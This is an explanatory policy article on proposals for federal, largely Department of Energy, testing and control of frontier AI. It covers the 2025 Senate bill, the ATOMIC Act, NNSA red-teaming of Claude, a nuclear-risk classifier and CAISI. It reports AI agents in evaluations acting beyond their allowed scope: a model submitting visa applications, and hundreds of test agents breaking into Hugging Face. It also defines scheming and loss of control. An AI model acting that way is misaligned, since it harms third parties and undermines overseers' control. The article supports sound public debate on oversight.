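# Nationalising AI oversight: proposals to put the US Department of Energy or another federal body in charge of frontier AI

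## What it means to nationalise AI oversight, and why the Department of Energy is proposed

Nationalisation means that the state takes ownership or operating control of a company or an activity. In the United States, the word now comes up in arguments about artificial intelligence (AI). Private companies build the most powerful AI systems and mostly decide for themselves when a system is safe enough to sell. Some members of Congress and some writers on AI policy want a federal department to test these systems before the public can use them, keep them under government guard, or build them in government laboratories. They most often name the Department of Energy, which is responsible for the country's nuclear weapons as well as its energy policy.

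These plans differ in whether the government would test AI systems, develop them or own them. In government testing, federal staff examine a system that a company has made. In government development, federal staff or their contractors make the system. Ownership is a separate matter, and determines who holds legal title and who takes the profits. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, for example, crash-tests cars, publishes the data and sets safety standards without building cars or owning a carmaker. Nationalising AI oversight in this narrow sense means that the state takes over the checking that companies now largely do themselves, though it may leave them alone in every other respect.

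### Models, weights and evaluations

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta are among the companies that make them. To train a model, a company runs enormous amounts of text and other data through a program that adjusts billions of internal numbers, called weights, until the output is good. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model on suitable computers without the company's permission or the safeguards it applies to its own service. Some proposals therefore focus on who holds the weights.

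Lawmakers also need a way to say which models a rule covers, and they often use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that went into training. The ATOMIC Act, a House bill of July 2026, sets its threshold at 10^26. (KSL's *Can we keep AI from risking national security?* (2026) gives the figure in operations per second, which would measure the speed of a computer and not the size of a training run. That looks like a slip.)

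An evaluation is a test of a model for dangerous abilities or behaviour. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes a recent example called DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that the company Scale AI developed with a federal testing centre. The questions cover work that could be used for good or harm, such as synthesising a protein. Scale tested roughly 30 frontier models, which were generally right about half the time, and the best scored about 67%. The models also answered most of the questions that they had themselves flagged as open to misuse. Evaluators also use red teaming, in which they play the attacker and try to get a model past its safeguards. Testers learn about the model from both methods, but the law determines whether they can act on what they find.

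### A ladder of control

Government control over AI can be light or heavy, and seven rungs cover most of what people have proposed.

1. Reporting. Companies tell the government what has gone wrong. In October 2026 Anthropic told the State Department that a model under test had submitted 20 visa applications through a public web form. The White House then told all AI companies to disclose and repair such incidents, as Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, first reported. Officials described this as an obligation, but according to Aydogan (2026), in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*, their statement specified no penalties.

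2. Voluntary testing. A company lets federal evaluators examine a model because it has agreed to. The Department of Commerce has agreements of this kind with five developers.

3. Mandatory testing. The law obliges a company to submit its model. A Senate bill of 2025 would give this task to the Department of Energy, with a penalty of at least $1 million a day for developers that stay out, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

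4. Licensing. A company needs permission to go ahead, and the regulator can refuse it. Nuclear power works this way: no utility may run a reactor without a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. For AI, the corresponding power is release authority, the power to decide whether a model may be offered outside the company that made it.

5. Custody of weights. The government has physical and legal control of the weights and of access to them. One can picture a model whose only copies sit in a guarded federal computing centre, where the company's own engineers need a pass to work on it. Supplying a copy falls well short of this. Under the Senate bill the department could ask for a model's weights and code, as FedScoop reported, but a company that supplies a copy still has the original.

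6. Operation. The government trains or runs the system, with its own staff or through a contractor. The U.S. Senate's *Department of Energy AI Act*, a 2024 bill that never became law, would have told the Secretary of Energy to develop AI models for open science and for national security.

7. Ownership. The state holds the title to the company or the equipment. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal corporation that has sold electricity since the 1930s, is a familiar American case.

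The order is rough, and a government on a high rung does not automatically hold the powers below it. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, put forward in July 2026, would give the government a veto over a company's main product without any ownership of the company. According to Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026), the Department of Homeland Security could order leading AI firms to slow or shut down models that the government considers too dangerous. The firms would have to build the technical means to do so.

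Suppose instead that the Treasury buys a tenth of an AI company's ordinary shares and takes no seat on the board. It would gain if the company prospered, but it could not decide whether a model goes on sale, because the other shareholders could outvote it. To control a company through its shares, a government needs a majority of the votes or a special right in the company's charter, such as the veto attached to a "golden share".

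Evaluators may learn more about a model through voluntary testing than officials learn from compulsory reports. The White House describes the reporting duty of October 2026 as compulsory, but it gives officials only the information that companies report. Under the voluntary testing agreements, developers frequently give evaluators versions of a model with the safeguards reduced or removed.

Because these powers are separable, a government can increase its control over private AI companies through many separate measures without taking ownership of them. This is usually called "soft nationalisation".

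### The department and its laboratories

Congress created the Department of Energy in 1977, and the department inherited the laboratories of the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian body that had taken over the wartime atomic bomb project. It now has 17 national laboratories, which employ more than 40,000 scientists, engineers and researchers, according to the 2024 bill. The department's National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) is responsible for nuclear weapons. The NNSA maintains the stockpile partly by computer simulation, using supercomputers that handle classified work, and it has others for unclassified research.

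Most of the laboratories are government-owned and contractor-operated. The government owns the site, buildings and equipment, and a university, nonprofit organisation or company manages the laboratory under contract and employs the scientists. The department sets the task and pays for it. A physicist at Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago, for example, works in a federal building on a federal mission but is employed by UChicago Argonne LLC. The company won the contract in an open competition in 2006, and its present term runs to September 2031, according to the DOE Office of Science's *Management and Operating (M&O) Contracts*.

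The arrangement dates from the Second World War, when the government asked the University of California to operate what is now Los Alamos National Laboratory. The aim was to recruit the best scientists, according to the DOE Office of Science's *Management & Operating (M&O) Contracts*, and Congress kept the arrangement after the war through the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. Today the government uses centres of this type for long-term research needs that neither its own staff nor ordinary contractors can meet as well. The Department of Energy's *Office of Laboratory Policy* lists 16 of them in the department. The remaining national laboratory, the National Energy Technology Laboratory, is staffed by federal employees. All but one of the 16 work under a "management and operating" contract, which no other federal agency may use. The federal government spent almost $19 billion on 22 such contracts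 in the 2015 fiscal year, according to *Actions Needed to Strengthen Acquisition Planning for Management and Operating Contracts* (2016), a report by Congress's auditors at GAO.

Under this structure, civil servants would not necessarily run frontier models placed in a national laboratory, even if the models were described as "government-run". In principle, an AI company could be the contractor, employing its own engineers at a site the government owns, for purposes the government sets.

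### Why not a new agency?

Supporters of the department point first to the resources it already has. A new agency would have to hire specialists, obtain security clearances for them and build secure computing before it could examine any models. The 2024 bill opens with a list of the department's assets: the laboratories' staff, the NNSA's classified computing, decades of work on supercomputers, and large scientific datasets, some of them secret. The department also has some experience testing AI models. Its *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes adversarial testing, particularly for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats and for cyber threats to the power grid.

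Secrecy is a further argument for choosing the Department of Energy, and the hardest to answer. The ATOMIC Act, introduced by Representatives Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would set up a programme under the NNSA to evaluate advanced AI for nuclear risks. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Reps. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy Introduces the ATOMIC Act* (2026) presents the national laboratories as the place to do the testing. The incidents defined in the bill include the generation of "restricted data", the legal term for secret information about nuclear weapons. If a model produces a plausible design for a weapon component, only someone who knows the real design can tell whether the output reveals a secret or is nonsense, and most people who know are inside the NNSA and its laboratories. Maloy told the Deseret News that people in different parts of the government already evaluate risks of this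 sort; her bill would bring them together in a formal team.

This argument supports the department as a tester of nuclear risks, but it weakens as the risks move away from weapons. Knowledge of warheads is little help in judging whether a model deceives its operators. The 2024 bill called for the department to study deception and unwanted autonomy too, but the drafters' list of the department's assets includes nothing specific to either. The list also comes from people who wanted to give the department $2.4 billion a year for five years, and it doesn't consider what a new agency could do with the same budget.

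Having the department judge frontier models could also create a conflict of interest, because it could be judging its own partners' products. The department leads the Genesis Mission, a federal programme to speed up science with AI. Companies have committed a combined $2.5 billion in computing, access to models and other support to the programme, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*.

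### Who does the testing now

Besides the Department of Energy and a new agency, another option is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which now handles most federal testing of frontier models. CAISI is a small unit of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Department of Commerce. In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after President Trump ordered agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence".

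CAISI tests models by agreement with their developers. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) confirmed that its partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI, which date from 2024, were continuing on revised terms. By then the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The agreements allow testing in classified settings, and evaluators from other parts of the government may take part. This matters for the secrecy argument because the Department of Energy's weapons experts could in principle contribute to CAISI's tests without the department taking charge of them.

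The center is weak because it is small and has little standing. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart has, the Associated Press reported in November 2026 in *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*. The administration hired a director in April and fired him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has filled in since. The center has stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular systems perform, though it still helps write voluntary guidance for companies. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that politics will influence the center's findings, while others think that closeness to the president could bring it prominence and money.

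All this helps the case for a larger and better-rooted tester. It does not show that the tester has to be the Department of Energy, since Congress could also give CAISI a bigger budget and a protected director, and OpenAI has already asked policymakers to put more money and support behind it. Nor would a move settle how much power the tester should have. Three questions keep these matters apart, and they apply to every proposal for federal control of AI:

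- Who tests the system, and with what access to it?
- Who may block it, either before release or afterwards?
- Who owns it or runs it?

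## The 2025 Senate bill for mandatory testing at the Department of Energy

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act on 29 September 2025. The bill, S. 2938, would require the developers of the largest AI models to take part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy, and would forbid them to release a model if they refused. The official text, U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), has only five sections, and most disputes about the bill concern a few phrases in them.

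The two senators had already published a framework for AI law in 2023. According to a summary by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, it began with a licensing regime under an independent oversight body. The stated purpose of their 2025 bill is to give Congress test data on which to base later rules, and it creates no licence or new body. In the Office of Sen. Josh Hawley's *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025), Hawley argued that the risks of AI were growing "unchecked and underreported", and Blumenthal complained that companies had rushed unsafe products to market, often without basic testing.

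### Which models and developers the bill covers

The bill applies to any AI system trained with more than 10^26 operations. A common rule of thumb is to multiply the number of weights in the model by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in its training data, and then by six. Training a model with 500 billion weights on 40 trillion tokens would therefore take about 1.2×10^26 operations, slightly above the bill's threshold.

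The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2×10^25 operations to train GPT-4, which it released in 2023. That is a fifth of the bill's threshold, so the bill wouldn't cover GPT-4. Epoch's estimate for Grok 3, which xAI released in 2025, is about 4.6×10^26, more than four times the threshold. Developers seldom publish these figures, and the bill doesn't require them to declare or register a training run, so the department would have to rely on companies to volunteer the information or on estimates like Epoch's. These estimates are good enough to classify both models, since the GPT-4 figure would have to be wrong by a factor of five to change the result. It would be harder to classify a model close to the threshold, where a smaller error could change the result.

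The Secretary of Energy may propose a different definition by rule, but it takes effect only after Congress enacts a joint resolution approving it. A joint resolution must go through both chambers and to the president like an ordinary law, so the Secretary can do little more than suggest a change. The 10^26 threshold could become outdated as developers find ways to get the same ability from less computing, and a dangerous model may one day fall below it. Computing is also getting cheaper, so companies far behind the frontier may exceed the threshold with models that raise no concern.

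The duties apply to any person who designs, codes, produces, owns or substantially modifies such a system for use in interstate or foreign commerce, including companies of any size. Someone who has only taken steps to start a training run already counts as a developer. If a large developer publishes the weights of a model above the threshold and a ten-person start-up reworks the model for use in hospitals, the start-up may also be a covered developer, depending on the meaning of "substantially modifies", which the bill does not define.

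### What a developer would have to do

A covered developer has two duties. It must participate in the programme, and it must give the Secretary, on request, whatever materials and information the programme needs. The bill lists what these may include:

- the underlying code;
- the training data;
- the weights;
- the "interface engine" or other implementation of the system;
- detailed information about the training and the model's architecture.

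The list gives examples and doesn't limit what the Secretary may request. It also doesn't require a company to send anything the Secretary hasn't requested.

Nobody may deploy an advanced system unless "that person is in compliance" with these duties. Under this wording, the ban applies to the company rather than the model, so a company that withheld the weights of one model could not lawfully release another.

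The bill does not require a model to pass a test, though some press coverage suggested that it did. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* described a ban that lasts until a model meets the bill's "required safety criteria", but the bill contains no such criteria. If the department's testers found that a model gives usable help with making a nerve agent, the department would have to report the risk to the developer. The developer could still release the model the next day without breaking this law, provided it had taken part in the testing and handed over what the Secretary asked for.

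Dean Ball, a senior fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology policy think tank, nevertheless called the bill "a federally mandated veto point on the future of AI", as Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) reported. This is wrong about the department's formal powers, because officials could not reject a model for what it can do. Ball is closer to right about how the process might work, because the bill sets no deadline for the department to finish a test and does not specify who decides which information is "necessary". A Secretary who wanted to delay a release could keep asking for more information, and the company would have to comply, go to court or risk the fine. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) reached a similar view. It found that the bill gives the department no authority to regulate developers, but judged that requiring them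 to supply information under threat of a penalty created a "de facto regulatory scheme".

The bill's timing is also awkward. The department has 90 days after enactment to set up the programme, but the section with the duties and the ban has no starting date, so it would normally take effect at once. Read literally, the bill would require developers to participate for up to three months in a programme that did not yet exist. A court would probably find a way around this, but it would be better for the bill to specify when the section takes effect.

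### The fine

A developer that breaks either duty, or releases a model despite the ban, would pay a fine of at least $1 million for each day of the violation. A company could therefore be fined for refusing to hand over weights even if it had nothing on sale.

Over a year, the minimum fine comes to $365 million. OpenAI's chief financial officer said its annualised revenue passed $20 billion in 2025, Sherwood News reported, so the fine would have been a little under 2% of that. Leading developers have grown since, and Reuters reported in August 2026, citing one source, that Anthropic's annualised revenue had topped $65 billion, which would make the fine about 0.6%. A company of this size could pay the minimum and keep its weights to itself, but the same sum would put a start-up out of business.

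The bill sets a minimum penalty but no maximum, and it does not specify who would set the amount or how a developer could contest it. A large company therefore could not count on paying only the minimum, and paying would not make the release lawful.

### What the department would do

The programme has eight activities:

1. Offer standardised, classified testing, and collect data on how likely each system is to be involved in an "adverse AI incident".
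2. Attack the models' safeguards with methods at least as strong as those expected in the real world, using red teams as skilled as sophisticated criminals or spies.
3. Arrange classified assessments by independent third parties, and blind evaluations, as far as feasible.
4. Give participants a formal report on the risks and safety measures that the tests identify.
5. Recommend containment protocols, contingency plans and ways to reduce the risks.
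6. Supply evidence for standards, guidelines and regulatory options.
7. Help Congress judge whether AI systems could reach superintelligence, escape human control or threaten humanity's existence.
8. Draft options for government oversight of superintelligence, including nationalisation.

The bill defines an adverse incident very broadly. The definition covers use as a weapon by a foreign adversary, threats to critical infrastructure, and "scheming", which means that a system deceives its designers or operators, for example by hiding what it can do. It also covers loss of control, including when a system "behaves contrary to its instruction". Read literally, that would include a chatbot that answers in English when its user has asked for French. The department would need its own scale of severity, or the data would mix trivial failures with grave ones. The definition also includes a significant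 erosion of "civil liberties, economic competition, and healthy labor markets", which no red team can observe in a laboratory and which has little to do with the national laboratories' expertise in weapons.

The Secretary must send Congress a detailed plan for permanent federal oversight within 360 days of enactment. If the programme takes its full 90 days to start, that leaves nine months for testing and writing the plan. The plan must recommend standards, certification procedures and licensing requirements, which could revive the licensing proposed in the 2023 framework. It must also outline automated, continuous monitoring of AI hardware and cloud computing, and suggest any new office, agency or funding that permanent oversight may need. The Secretary must update the plan every year, and the programme ends after seven years unless Congress renews it.

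Both sponsors promised that the public would learn from the programme, but the bill doesn't require anyone to publish a version of the test reports or the plan. The tests are classified, the reports go to the participants, and the plan goes to Congress.

### The nationalisation clause

The eighth activity is the most contested part of the bill. If superintelligence starts to look likely, the department must draft options for stopping or controlling its development, "including potential nationalization or other strategic measures".

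Under this clause, officials would write proposals but could not seize anything. If the department recommended a takeover, Congress would still have to pass a law authorising it, and the Fifth Amendment would require the government to pay the owners just compensation. Reason's *Democrats and Republicans Both Want To Regulate AI* wrongly states that the bill would allow the department "to nationalize the technology" if it judged adverse events probable enough.

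*Reason* used this reading to argue that fewer people will work on frontier AI if the government has the right to take any company whose product is too good. If the bill grants no such right, most of the argument fails, but a weaker version still holds. Investors care about what a government may do later, so an official paper that lists nationalisation as an option could make them more cautious, even if Congress never acted on it. Nobody has measured how large that effect would be. The sponsors reply that planning for extreme scenarios is a strength of the bill, as Biometric Update reported.

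The options may also become relevant sooner than the word "superintelligence" suggests. Writers on AI usually keep the term for systems that exceed people across most tasks. The bill's definition includes systems that only match people across most domains, provided that they can work alone for long stretches on broad goals and could potentially modify themselves in ways that escape human control. It includes systems that someone could "easily" modify to do all this, too.

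### Internal use and the break-in at Hugging Face

The bill defines "deploy" as releasing a system, selling it or otherwise providing access to it outside the developer's custody. This includes publishing the weights but not running the model inside the company.

An incident in July 2026 shows how much this leaves out. AI agents that OpenAI was putting through a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents joined the attack, although they were supposed to be isolated from each other.

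If S. 2938 had been law, the ban would probably not have applied, because OpenAI was running the agents for its own test and had given no outsider access to them. The agents reached Hugging Face's systems, but that is different from OpenAI providing the model to Hugging Face or anyone else. An earlier release of the same model to customers would not change this, because the evaluation was internal use.

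The other duties would have applied. The bill covers a developer from the first steps towards a training run, so the Secretary could have asked for the weights well before July, and the department's red teams might have seen how such agents behave when told to break into systems. But the Secretary could not have ordered OpenAI to contain the test better or to stop it. The break-in would have counted as a loss of control, because the agents went beyond the scope their operators intended, but the bill attaches no consequence to an incident and does not require a company to report one.

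The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against the development of superintelligence, welcomed the bill in *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025) but regretted that developers need not disclose anything before training begins or before they use a system internally. The criticism is fair, although the Secretary may ask for information at either stage and the company must answer. Officials can only ask about models they know or suspect exist, and with an automatic duty to disclose they would not have to guess.

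Disclosure alone would not have kept the agents out of Hugging Face, either. That would require rules on how companies contain dangerous tests, and those rules would have to bind the government too. S. 2938 requires the department to run attacks at least as strong as real ones but sets no standard for isolating its own test agents. Some later bills define risk more broadly. Under *The Frontier Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), for instance, catastrophic risk can arise from the "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model, which includes work that stays inside the company.

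### Money and secrets

S. 2938 provides no funding, so the department would have to start within 90 days using its existing money and staff. By contrast, the Department of Energy AI Act of 2024 would have provided $2.4 billion a year, and a rival draft authorises $100 million a year for CAISI, according to LawAI.

The department could not simply fund the testing from its nuclear weapons budget. U.S. Code's *Appropriate scoping of artificial intelligence research within the administration* restricts the NNSA's spending on AI research, applications and computing to the agency's nuclear security missions from fiscal year 2026. Congress enacted this limit in the annual defence policy law, as Emerging Technology Observatory's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 3117* records. Those missions should cover testing whether a model reveals warhead designs, but probably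 not whether it deceives its operators in an office. The law lets other parts of the department run a national security programme on AI, so the Secretary would have to find the money there.

The bill also has no clause to protect trade secrets. Developers would still have some protection, because general federal law makes it a crime for officials to disclose trade secrets without authority and exempts those secrets from public records requests. But model weights must also be stored securely, and the bill sets no security standard for the copies the department collects and no limit on how long it may keep them.

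The Foundation for American Innovation, the think tank where Ball works, pressed this point against a later draft with the same provisions. *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Is a Disaster* (2026) counted 159 successful intrusions into the department's systems between 2010 and 2014. It also cited the SolarWinds breach of 2020, in which Russian intelligence got into business networks at the department and the NNSA, and a breach in July 2025 at the Kansas City plant that makes most of the non-nuclear parts of American nuclear weapons. It argued that if the agency that guards the nuclear arsenal suffers such breaches, every copy of the weights it receives gives foreign spies another target.

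The history is a good reason for caution, but it is weaker evidence about the systems that would hold the weights. The SolarWinds intruders reached business networks, but the bill would not require the department to keep weights there, and the testing is to be classified. The critics also concede that AI companies, which have strong commercial reasons to protect their weights, sometimes fail to. Still, a second copy adds risk however well the first is guarded. The bill could easily have reduced that risk by letting the department's testers work on the company's premises, or by requiring the Secretary to explain why access without a copy would not be enough.

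### Compulsion or agreement

The foundation's broader objection is that the programme duplicates CAISI, which already has relationships with the developers and the national laboratories. The foundation supports federal testing before release but wants it to be voluntary. It describes the voluntary system as a "healthy equilibrium" that Congress should strengthen with funding and a firm legal basis.

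Supporters of the bill object that companies can decline voluntary testing, and may be most likely to do so when a test would embarrass them. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argued in FedScoop's *Energy Department would host AI risk program under Senate bill* that if the innovators are right that AI can supersede human intelligence, Congress has to get serious about federal oversight. MIRI values the bill for similar reasons. It would let the government see what companies are building, and would set a precedent for imposing even small burdens on AI development where necessary.

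The case against the bill depends on how much it would burden developers. *Reason* objected that compliance would take time and resources that companies could spend on keeping America's lead, and the White House was warning in the same weeks that regulation could hamper innovation and competition with China, according to Axios' *Hawley and Blumenthal unveil AI evaluation bill*. The bill permits either a handover of files that takes a few days or an open-ended evaluation by an office without a budget. The handover would hardly decide a race with China, but the evaluation might delay a model for months, and a model can lose its lead within weeks. A deadline for the department, after which a developer that had cooperated could go ahead, would meet much of the objection while keeping testing compulsory.

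### Senator Blackburn's draft

In March 2026, Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, included the programme in a much larger proposal, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act. The name is an acronym of a longer title that begins *The Republic Unifying Meritocratic Performance Advancing Machine intelligence*. Her office's draft runs to nearly 300 pages and also covers children's safety, copyright and liability, among many other subjects.

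Title VI repeats S. 2938 almost word for word, including the threshold, the duties, the ban, the fine, the deadlines and the nationalisation clause. Like S. 2938, it provides no money for the programme and sets no security standard for the weights. Roll Call's *AI draft bill would revamp online landscape* (2026) noted that the draft elsewhere gives CAISI a permanent basis in law. The government would then have two testers of frontier models: CAISI, which works by agreement, and the programme, which can compel developers to take part. Title VI has no rule for dividing the work between them.

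The draft bears President Trump's name but fits poorly with his policy. On 20 March 2026 the White House published a legislative framework that called for a "minimally burdensome national standard" for AI. An endorsement in Office of Sen. Marsha Blackburn's *Blackburn Announces Growing Momentum for TRUMP AMERICA AI Act* defends the proposal on the grounds that private investment has opened possible paths to superintelligence, so the Department of Energy urgently needs more ability to test the most advanced systems for strategic risks. On this view, the department's testing is a matter of national security more than of business regulation. That position is easier to defend for weapons than for the labour markets that Title VI also covers.

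Blackburn released her text as a discussion draft, with the bill number and committee left blank. A discussion draft has no formal standing in the Senate until a member introduces it.

### The ATOMIC Act

Like the Senate bill, the House bill of July 2026 puts its programme in the Department of Energy, but it covers only nuclear risks. Representative Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, introduced the ATOMIC Act on 27 July with Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, as cosponsor. U.S. Congress' *AI Threat Output and Monitoring Incident Containment Act* (2026) lists it as H.R. 9965. The nuclear risks it covers include the release of secret weapons information, loss of control of nuclear weapons or facilities, a foreign adversary or terrorist group getting into such a system, and scheming that involves weapons or stockpiles. Because of this narrow scope, the programme's place in the NNSA fits the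 spending limit on that agency's AI money.

The bill also covers fewer companies. According to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, it applies only to developers that have invested at least $2 billion in AI over the previous five years. Deseret News (2026) reports that it would also apply to developers that invested less but used an enormous amount of computing, which would bring in more companies. By the sponsors' account, the ten-person start-up with its hospital model would be exempt. Developers covered by the bill would have to provide secure access and technical information, and the bill promises to protect their trade secrets, which S. 2938 does not. The department would report to Congress within a year and update the report annually for seven years.

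The sponsors' summary does not mention a ban on release, a daily fine or options for nationalisation. Andrew Caprio, an aide to Maloy, told the Deseret News that the programme amounts to research and is "not putting guardrails on it", and that lawmakers would discuss guardrails later. Most of what critics disliked in the Senate bill is therefore missing, or at least postponed.

The exemption for smaller developers is questionable because a small company can also build a model that provides dangerous information about weapons. Caprio answered that many smaller companies, such as the Chinese developer DeepSeek, train their models on the output of the large ones. He predicted that tests of the leading models would in effect test the others too. This may be true for knowledge, since a model trained on another's answers is unlikely to provide much more information about warheads than the original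 could. But a developer can copy a model's abilities without its refusals, so a good result for the original would reveal little about the copy's safeguards.

### Where the bills stand

None of the three proposals had become law by December 2026. The Senate referred S. 2938 to its Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation on the day it was introduced, and LegisLetter's *S. 2938* still showed that referral as the latest action in June 2026. The committee's chairman is Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican who proposed in 2025 to withhold broadband money from states that passed AI laws. ExchangeMonitor's *Bill to direct NNSA to establish AI program reaches House committee* (2026) reported that the ATOMIC Act had gone to the House Science, Space and Technology Committee, and AIP's *AI Threat Output and Monitoring Incident Containment Act of 2026* listed no step after the bill's introduction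 in August. Any bill that this Congress has not passed when it ends on 3 January 2027 lapses, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

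## What the Department of Energy already does with AI

Under S. 2938, the Department of Energy would have 90 days to start testing frontier models with the money and staff it already has. Its weapons experts have tested models for nuclear risk since 2024, and its laboratories run a large programme of AI research. The department appears to have done much less work on deception and loss of control, which the bill also covers. It has far less computing power than the companies whose models it would test.

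### Nuclear tests of Claude

The NNSA began testing Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024 and later moved on to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). NNSA experts red-teamed the models by posing as people who wanted help with a weapon. They worked in a top-secret computing environment, which Anthropic believed was a first for a frontier model. Marina Favaro, who oversees national security policy at Anthropic, later discussed the work in a WIRED interview, excerpted in Briefly's *Anthropic Has a Plan to Keep Its AI From Building a Nuclear*. She said the NNSA had gone on to test successive Claude models in its secure cloud and had sent the company feedback.

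A company can't do this alone, because only people who know the real designs can judge the answers, and they can't freely explain their judgements. An NNSA physicist who called a component in Claude's answer "too thick" would reveal part of the real design. The company can't safely write its own answer key either, because under the Atomic Energy Act, nuclear weapon design information is secret from the moment anyone produces it, even someone who has never seen a government document.

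The same secrecy prevents outsiders from checking the tests. Reporting which questions a model answered correctly would help reveal the secrets, so the public has to trust the NNSA and the company.

The WIRED story also raises a doubt about how much a chatbot could help someone build a nuclear weapon. The original science is 80 years old, and the story describes the weapons' manufacture as "a solved problem". A would-be bomb-maker's main obstacle is usually getting enough enriched uranium or plutonium, which no chatbot can supply. But a model might help someone combine scattered public facts or correct a mistake, and the NNSA's experts are better placed than anyone to judge how much that would help.

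### The classifier

In August 2025 Anthropic announced that it had built a classifier with the NNSA and the national laboratories. A classifier is a program that sorts text into categories, as a spam filter does with email. This one scans conversations with Claude to separate possible work on a nuclear weapon from harmless talk about reactors, medicine or policy.

After a year of red teaming, the NNSA drew up a list of warning signs at a low enough classification level to share with Anthropic, which turned the list into a classifier. They needed examples to test it, but the NNSA couldn't release its secrets and Anthropic didn't want to hand over its users' conversations. Anthropic therefore took sample prompts from the NNSA and generated more than 300 artificial ones, a figure reported in FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. The NNSA checked the classifier's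 scores against the correct labels, and Anthropic made changes and reran the test.

Anthropic reported that the classifier caught 94.8% of the concerning prompts, flagged none of the harmless ones, and labelled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. These are preliminary figures from the company that built it, based on a small test of 300 prompts. If every error was a missed threat, the percentages imply that about 73% of the prompts were concerning, which leaves about 80 harmless ones. Even with no false alarms on 80 harmless prompts, the classifier's true false-alarm rate could be almost 4%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

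Even a low false-positive rate matters, because concerning conversations are rare. Suppose one in every 1,000 conversations about nuclear subjects is concerning, and the classifier wrongly flags 1% of the others. In 100,000 such conversations, it would catch about 95 of the 100 concerning ones and raise about 1,000 false alarms. Someone would have to review more than ten flagged conversations to find each concerning one.

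Anthropic did find false alarms when it ran the classifier on a share of Claude's traffic. News from the Middle East had led many people to ask about nuclear weapons, and the classifier flagged some of their conversations. A second system, which summarises several flagged conversations together, correctly identified them as harmless. The classifier also flagged some of Anthropic's own red teamers, who did not know it was running. That is encouraging, but the red teamers used openly alarming prompts, and a careful person trying to build a bomb would hide the purpose of their questions.

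The classifier protects only the service it runs on, not a stolen copy of the weights. Anthropic promised to share the approach with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, but those developers are free to ignore it.

Anthropic did most of the engineering, but the list of warning signs is the part of the project most relevant to who should oversee AI. Only an agency with knowledge of the secrets and authority over them could have written the list and decided what to release.

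The partnership also depended on good relations between the company and the government. In early 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after a quarrel over military uses of Claude. An NNSA spokesperson then said the Department of Energy was reviewing all its contracts with the company and all its uses of the technology (Salem, 2026, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*). Federally funded laboratories did not know whether they could keep using Claude, according to *Can your lab still use Claude?* (Buntz, 2026). A legal duty to submit models for testing would still bind the company during such a quarrel, but it wouldn't stop an administration from ending the tests itself.

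### The Mjölnir testbed

In April 2026 the department's cybersecurity office and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California opened Mjölnir, a platform for testing AI models used in the energy sector. Utilities, grid operators, equipment vendors and researchers upload a model and attack it to see how well it resists.

The platform measures how likely a model is to behave wrongly or unsafely, expose sensitive data, or perform worse when part of the system fails or an attacker gets in (Edwards 2026, *CESER, Lawrence Livermore National Lab Unveil AI Cybersecurity Testbed*). For example, a utility choosing between two models that forecast electricity demand could feed both slightly falsified weather readings and see which forecast is further off. The department promises "apples-to-apples comparisons" that show which model is more robust and by how much, according to FedScoop's *DOE launches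 AI testbed to evaluate models for energy operations*.

Mjölnir gives the department practice in attacking models outside the nuclear field. It helps buyers find out whether a model can withstand an attack, but no one is required to act on a bad result. The Senate bill focuses more on whether a model could carry out an attack. Mjölnir probably suits smaller or openly published models better, because a utility that rents access to a frontier model has no weights to upload.

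### The Genesis Mission

Most of the department's AI work is scientific, and since November 2025 it has been part of the Genesis Mission. President Trump created the programme by executive order and compared its urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project.

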